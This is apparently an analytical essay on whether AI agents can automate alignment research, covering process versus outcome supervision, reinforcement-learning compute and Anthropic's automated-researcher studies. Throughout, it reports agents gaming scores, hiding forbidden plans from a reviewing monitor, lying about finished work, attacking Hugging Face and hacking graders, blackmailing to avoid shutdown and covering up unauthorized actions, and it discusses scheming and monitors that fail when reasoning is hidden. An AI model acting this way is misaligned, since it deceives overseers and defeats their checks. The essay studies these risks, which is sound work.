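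If 4 of 16 attempts fix the run, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes everything the agent did in the successful attempts more likely, including commands that didn't help. This works because helpful commands appear more often in successes than in failures, though the difference only becomes clear over a great many attempts. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the group.

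Outcome training also depends on a good final check. An agent could keep the error from rising sharply by setting the learning rate to zero, so that the model never changes. A poorly designed check would reward this, while a person rating the steps would probably notice. But the same person might mark down a strange-looking step that leads to the answer.

### What the mathematics experiment showed

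Leike's best evidence for rating steps came from an OpenAI experiment he had worked on. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and asked people to mark each step as right, wrong or unclear. They trained one grading model on the resulting 800,000 labels, which covered 75,000 solutions, and another only on whether each solution reached the correct answer. Each grader then chose the best of many solutions to problems outside its training data.

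The grader trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, and it did better than the other grader no matter how many solutions they chose from. It also scored higher, 73% to 64%, on recent American school exams and competitions in mathematics and science. The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, and the step-trained grader again did better.

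Leike told Filan that step-by-step feedback had turned out much more effective, but that it was "very unclear" whether it would compete with training on final results in the long run. Lightman and colleagues' experiment could not answer that question. They had built a better grader of solutions, but never used either grader to train the model that wrote them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) obscured this by announcing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", though it warned that nobody knew how well the results would carry over to other subjects.

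OpenAI also saw a safety advantage in rating the steps, which trains a model to reason in ways people approve of. Rewarding only the answer can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to succeed. Safer methods often make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. OpenAI thought this tax was negative in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also made the model more capable.

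### Outcome training takes over

OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model, a model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek described its own method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained the first version of its model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. During training, the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had taught it to do either.

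DeepSeek avoided trained graders for reasoning problems, whether they judged steps or whole answers, because models learned to exploit them in large training runs. It had tried grading steps early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the full report, says DeepSeek stopped because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and because a model that graded them "inevitably leads to reward hacking". *VeriGate* (2026), which tries to combine step grades with a final check, similarly argues that a trustworthy final check is difficult to fool, whereas a step grader is a trained model with errors that another model can learn to exploit.

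Having people rate the steps would avoid some of these errors, but agents now take far too many steps for that. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained two models on long agent tasks. Each model update uses about 25,000 attempts, and an average attempt is 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, compared with the few thousand that Leike had in mind. If each attempt contained 100 steps, one update would require 2.5 million ratings, three times as many as OpenAI collected for its whole experiment.

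Developers have since returned to giving feedback on steps, as a supplement to outcome training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, explains in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that a final reward is a noisy guide to what went wrong in a long attempt. If an agent makes hundreds of valid tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects its reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. Xiaomi has graders compare the attempts at each problem, so that a good solution earns a higher reward than one that merely passes the tests. This grading accounts for 12.7% of what it spends on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

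Leike's fixed recipe has held up less well. Coding agents now write and revise their own plans, keep notes in files for jobs that involve more text than the model can take in at once, and start subagents for parts of the work. A subagent often gets the kind of small, self-contained task that Leike described, but another agent chooses the task. Cursor says on its product page that Composer 2.5, which learned from long coding tasks, "stays on the goal through hundreds of tool calls".

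Leike never said that his method would produce the most capable researcher. He was willing to accept a high alignment tax for a system that only OpenAI would use. OpenAI never built such a system. Its researchers use Codex, which it also sells, so their research agent has to compete with other companies' products. Leike may still have been right that a system without long-run goals could do a lot of useful research. Developers did little to test his method because they had a more capable alternative and strong commercial reasons to choose it.

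### How much computing power did it take?

Amodei had already changed his mind about reinforcement learning once. In 2020 he thought the best way forward might be to do as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. In August 2023 he told Patel that he no longer expected longer tasks to need "a substantial amount of additional compute". He attributed his earlier view to thinking about reinforcement learning in the wrong way and underestimating how much models had learned on their own.

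The first reasoning models fitted this expectation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts the figure at about 20%. It also quotes a January 2025 essay in which Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains".

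In the same passage, Amodei wrote that companies were working to raise that spending to "hundreds of millions and billions". OpenAI had already used ten times as much computing power to train o3 as o1, and Epoch AI thinks the figure almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) advertised Amodei's abandoned idea of 2020, announcing that the company had used its cluster of 200,000 chips for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that this was ten times as much as for Grok 3.

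| Model | Date | Reinforcement learning | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5%, or 20% by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 2025 | 140,000 GPU-hours | Under 1% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 10 times as much as o1 | Unknown |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 10 times as much as Grok 3 | "At pretraining scale" |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | October 2026 | $2.6 million | Perhaps a sixth |

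The last share is a rough estimate. Xiaomi's larger model uses 42 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, this took 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's base model cost about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. At that price, Xiaomi's pretraining would have cost about $15 million. Cursor reports that 85% of the computing power for Composer 2.5 went into its own training of another company's base model, but that figure includes further pretraining.

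It is less clear whether long tasks needed all this extra computing power. Xiaomi's larger model scored 58.4 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, before its main reinforcement learning and 72.6 after it. The model started with four-fifths of its final score, which supports Amodei's view that models learn a lot on their own. But Xiaomi had already trained it on records of agents at work, and some of those agents had probably been trained with reinforcement learning.

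The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns from scaling reinforcement learning are poor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference usually takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains how Ord got this figure from OpenAI's charts for o1. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a 100-fold increase in inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. The gain from reinforcement learning was only about half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

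Epoch AI doubts the exact figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' computing axes and better algorithms have probably improved the returns since. It notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, but it agrees with Ord that the gains come largely from models making good use of longer outputs. Developers therefore pay for longer tasks both in training and whenever somebody runs the model.

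Amodei's later account also implies high costs. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic saw performance improve in a "log-linear" way with training time on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks, as other companies had reported for mathematics contests. This means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score, so a lab that wants steady gains has to keep multiplying its spending.

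Amodei was therefore right that reinforcement learning would teach models longer tasks and that it would be cheap at first, but he was wrong about how much labs would go on to spend. A little reinforcement learning was enough for the reasoning models of early 2025, whose time horizons were an hour or two, and labs may have spent more on it because it kept improving their models. But nobody has shown that a lab could have reached a time horizon of 27 hours on the same budget.

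### Working towards a goal for a day, and having one

Leike hoped to do without long-run goals partly for safety, because a system that only answers the next question has less reason to deceive people about its plans. The agents of 2026 clearly pursue goals, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in models' ability to do so. But an agent that spends a day repairing a training run is pursuing a goal from its instructions rather than a lasting goal of its own, which it would keep pursuing whatever people asked it to do.

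There is a serious argument that outcome training pushes models towards lasting goals. Training tasks have different aims, but a few things help with almost all of them, such as wider access to computers, more time and a lenient grader. Outcome training rewards whatever works, so it could strengthen a general tendency to seek these things. R1-Zero learned to check its work without being told to, which shows that this kind of training can produce habits nobody asked for. Amodei told Patel that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to tasks nobody can check, and unwanted habits might carry over too.

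Some agents have gone well beyond what people wanted. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly by deleting features from working programs and asking the model to rebuild them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. OpenAI's agents went much further when they attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded them.

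The case against lasting goals starts with the variety of training tasks. A model works on a database in one attempt and a web page in the next, and it would earn less reward if it were still pursuing the first task's goal during the second. Training should therefore produce a model that takes up any goal it is given and drops it afterwards. Composer's tricks fit this description, because they all served the task Cursor had set. Much of an agent's persistence also comes from outside the model. The instructions, the notes and the program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step all keep it working toward its goal, and a new session without them starts without that goal.

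Both arguments are plausible, and the known incidents fit either. The behaviour of Composer and of OpenAI's agents shows that outcome training can produce agents that treat restrictions as obstacles. Such agents are dangerous even if their goals don't outlast the job. But their behaviour is weak evidence of lasting goals, because an agent without them could also cheat to earn a task's reward. An agent that gave up reward to pursue the same unrequested aim across many unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence.

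## Is there an automated alignment researcher yet?

OpenAI's 2023 goal was a system that could do alignment research at roughly human level and that people could trust to do it. As of December 2026, no lab has shown that it has one. Agents can do some alignment research on their own when a program can score the result, and in two Anthropic studies they outscored human researchers. But people still chose the problems and built the tests, and there is much less evidence that an agent's findings are reliable when no such test exists.

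### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic took the first of its two problems from the Superalignment team. If people ever supervise AI much smarter than themselves, they will sometimes give it wrong feedback, and the AI might learn what they meant or learn to copy their mistakes. Nobody can test this directly yet, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

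They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, getting some of them wrong, and a much stronger model, the student, learned from those labels. They also trained a second copy of the strong model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling, the best they could expect from the student. They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

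PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matched its teacher would get 0, and one that reached the ceiling would get 1.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. This is possible because a strong model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to bring out that ability.

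The students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the skill that reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the results, acknowledged that the confidence method still did not work on this task. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tried several ways to improve the students and found that only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently.

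A high PGR shows that a strong model is using its ability on a task, but not that the model is honest or would behave well on other tasks. Burns and colleagues also noted two ways their experiment might be too easy. A future model will know a great deal about how people think, so it may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. And GPT-4 had seen plenty of human-level answers in pretraining, whereas a superhuman model will have few examples of superhuman work to learn from.

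The measure is also unstable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. If the teacher scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a chance gain of one percentage point adds 0.5 to the student's PGR.

### Nine copies of Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared their findings on a forum. The agents proposed methods, ran the experiments and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

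The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had half a billion. They had to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's methods had done worst.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

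That was an impressive result, but the comparison favours the agents, which could invent new methods while the two people were adapting known ones. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, those hours would cost $16,800, so the agents did far better for roughly the same price.

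The agents could also submit unlimited predictions and keep the best-scoring one, so part of the 0.97 may be luck on one set of test questions. To check for this, the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned method's score. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

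A trial in Anthropic's production training went less well. The researchers used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues describe a different one, which had scored 0.78. That method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own predictions. Sonnet 4's predictions on the production data were too weak to correct much, at least when the researchers elicited them in a simple way. Nobody seems to have published a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

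Some agents gamed the score. They found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without the teacher's help, kept only their lucky runs, or worked out hidden answers from the scores the server returned. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

The study also tested how much direction the agents need. Giving each one a different, vague starting point helped a lot. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline. The agents did worse with a fixed workflow, in which they had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code and so on, than with no workflow. Without one, they ran small experiments to test an idea before committing to it. This is further evidence against the fixed recipe that Leike had in mind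 in 2023.

Anthropic wrote that the result was "certainly not a sign" that frontier models had become general-purpose alignment scientists. Anthropic had chosen the problem because it had a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second study, from August 2026, was closer to the ordinary work of making a model behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten failures to reduce, including deception, inventing facts, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

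The agents couldn't simply have the small model imitate Claude or any other stronger model. Another copy of Claude read their code before each run to enforce this. For each of three to five public benchmarks, a separate program measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

It combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes a poor result on one benchmark more than an ordinary average does. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the three gaps, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1).

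The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with those methods also beat the untrained model in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that tempt another to misbehave. No method had been chosen for its Petri score, so this is probably the best evidence that the agents changed how the models behaved rather than just teaching them to pass certain benchmarks.

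#### The comparison with researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, then implemented and scored their 30 ideas. All 28 had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

The figures in Anthropic's summary make the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average for six researchers. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

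The people also couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. For three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities too much. An agent that got such a result could change its method and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly. The agents' advantage there came more from testing and refining than from an insight the experts had missed. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from, the agents did about as well as those that chose their own direction. The agents had read the same literature as the researchers, so an expert's idea may have added little to what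 they knew.

#### What the fixes cost

Anthropic's summary is too generous in saying that the agents improved benchmark scores without degrading capabilities. For all ten failures, the models followed detailed instructions less well after training, and for five, their instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the capability check because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A model that follows fewer of its user's instructions is also less aligned in that respect, so some fixes replaced one alignment failure with another.

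Chen and colleagues also note that they measured only a few capabilities and didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The second limitation matters because agents seem to pick up many of their bad habits during reinforcement learning.

#### Aligning a stronger model

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Leike hoped automated researchers would repeat this step, each aligning a somewhat better successor. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

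The result is promising, but the early version that Sonnet 5 started from had already learned from some alignment data, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the final score. A fairer comparison would test both versions in a way that neither Sonnet 5 nor Anthropic's training staff had used.

### Which alignment research can agents do?

In a January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". He said Claude already wrote almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment team, ran standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the transcript reading. Claude models since 3.7 Sonnet had also been good enough to pass the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants.

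The team's managers valued this help, but not enormously. In an informal poll in late 2025, they said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That implies the tools made each person 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive, by the same calculation that gave 1.7 for OpenAI's similar survey a year later.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it, which helps show what is missing. The table applies these categories to alignment.

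| Kind of research | Example | How people judge it | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Lower a model's deception score | They look at the number | Agents outscored researchers in two studies |
| Ordinary experimental science | Find out why a model deceives people | They see whether the explanation fits the data and predicts new results | Agents do most of the routine work, under direction |
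| Conceptual research | Decide what tests on today's models can show about a superintelligence | They think and argue about it | Very little |

Both Anthropic studies belong in the first row. People had already decided that deception was a problem, built benchmarks for it and checked that they made sense. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents would have nothing to optimise for if a failure were too new or rare to have a benchmark. A good human alignment researcher can sometimes notice such a failure and work out how to measure it.

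Leike expects researchers to overcome this weakness in several ways. They could write a scoring guide for a vague problem and keep revising it until agents couldn't easily cheat. They could also train models on examples of good research judgment, or let the models try many ideas and keep the interesting results. The April study supports the last idea, because its agents succeeded in several directions that the authors had expected to fail. But that study could use the PGR to show which attempts had worked. Essays about superintelligence have no such score, so somebody would still have to work out which of a thousand plausible ones were right.

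Leike also admitted that Anthropic had made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He hoped this wouldn't matter much because judgment calls took up only a small fraction of his team's research time. But his team would still have to make those calls itself, so the system would be a very good research assistant or intern rather than the researcher OpenAI described in 2023.

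### Would a lab be right to trust one?

Leike also had reasons for optimism about trust. He had been nervous in early 2025, when reinforcement learning seemed to be making models lie and cheat more. By the end of the year, automated audits showed large improvements in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Claude, some simple training data had almost eliminated one group of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

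Other researchers saw the same improvement but were less reassured. Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models were also better aligned, but that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

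The events of the summer, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, gave the worriers more support. In September OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned models, and that it could not assume alignment would keep pace with capabilities. Full self-improvement is a more distant target than an automated researcher working under human supervision, so the admission doesn't rule out trusting such a researcher with some tasks, but it does mean that OpenAI could not hand over the whole problem, as the 2023 plan eventually required.

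Anthropic has similar problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, says that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. It also says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

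That remark is a reason for caution about the August study. Its agents found fixes that worked on new benchmarks for the same failure, and even on larger models. But those benchmarks were fairly short and tested for a failure that the training had targeted, whereas an automated researcher would work for days on problems that its alignment training did not include.

#### How often do agents cheat?

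The published cheating rates range from 2.4% to 45%, largely because they come from very different situations. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of the benchmarks into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result.

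The highest rates of cheating and lying come from coding tasks that can't be solved honestly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the companies' own reports on their spring 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing the job in 29% of cases.

An agent on ordinary work would cheat far less often than that. But an alignment researcher will also meet problems it can't solve, and "I could not make this model safe" may be the most valuable thing it ever reports. Hiding a failure to align a powerful model could cause a disaster, which is far worse than the afternoon somebody loses when an agent hides a failure to finish a program.

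Even 2.4% is a lot for a system that makes many attempts. Over 150 attempts, the chance of at least one case of cheating is

1 − 0.976¹⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

if the attempts are independent. A lab that keeps only the highest score will tend to pick out the cheating attempts if cheating raises the score. Chen and colleagues avoided this by reading every transcript with a monitor, and they think it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing.

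That method may not keep working. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team hopes to compensate by examining the model's internal activity directly. Until such methods work reliably, each new generation of agents may be better at research but harder to check.

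### Could honest agents get alignment wrong?

Much of the debate about trust concerns scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues an aim of its own. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no agent schemed. This is probably the most serious argument against handing the work over to AI, because it would still hold even if we could catch every scheming AI.

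Their argument starts from a lab's ultimate need to estimate how likely its next model is to be dangerous. The lab can't release the model and wait for harm, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much that evidence shows. Bowkis and colleagues describe such judgments as fuzzy and hard to supervise, because there are no clear criteria for a good answer and people are systematically bad at recognising one.

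Training on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers spot 80. Training removes 76 of those 80 but none of the 20 they missed. Reviewers now find 4 errors instead of 80, so the work looks 20 times better, but they still miss 20 of the 24 errors that remain.

Combining many studies creates another problem. Suppose that agents produce ten studies, and that each is twice as likely to come out reassuring if the next model is safe as it is if the model is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent reassuring studies would reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But agents with the same training may all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance, after all ten studies, that the theory is wrong and the studies show nothing, the chance of scheming is about

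0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is fifty times higher, even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would barely lower it. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they come from different places and often enjoy proving one another wrong. A lab's agents, by contrast, may all be copies of one model.

Other sciences recover from this kind of error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory. Carlsmith points out that a lab can also recover when its capabilities research goes wrong, because it loses money on a failed training run and then tries again. If a lab mistakenly judges a dangerous model to be safe, it may not get a second attempt.

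#### The case for trying anyway

Carlsmith shares many of these worries but still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He would start with research that experiments can test, and have huge numbers of agents use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, they could study how models behave on tasks people can check, and use the results to predict how the models will behave on slightly harder ones. He thinks this is worth trying because AI may soon speed up capabilities research so much that human alignment researchers can't keep up alone.

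Commercial incentives may help too. Companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies also need ways to judge work that has no simple score, so they will spend money on the problem. Carlsmith worries that they may solve it too late, after labs have automated capabilities research and built far more powerful systems.

Leike's reply builds on his 2023 argument that the first automated researcher only has to be about as good as his own team. People in the field can understand work at that level, and if they could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could a human-level system.

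At least for the first generation of agents, this is a good answer to the fear that they will produce arguments humans can't understand. It is less convincing about errors that reviewers miss in arguments they do understand. As Carlsmith notes, reviewers also have less reason to assume good faith from an AI than from a colleague.

Leike also suggests asking models to repeat the most interesting results many times. That would catch lucky runs, which made up most of the cheating in the August study, but it would do little about a wrong assumption that every copy shares. Using models from several companies would help more, though those models learn from much of the same text, and a lab would have to trust a competitor's model with its research.

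Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could show how bad the problem is with existing models, rather than concluding that labs should abandon the idea. In one, researchers would give an agent the records of a half-finished project whose outcome it could not have learned in training, and compare its conclusions with those that people eventually reached. In another, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with other agents' help.
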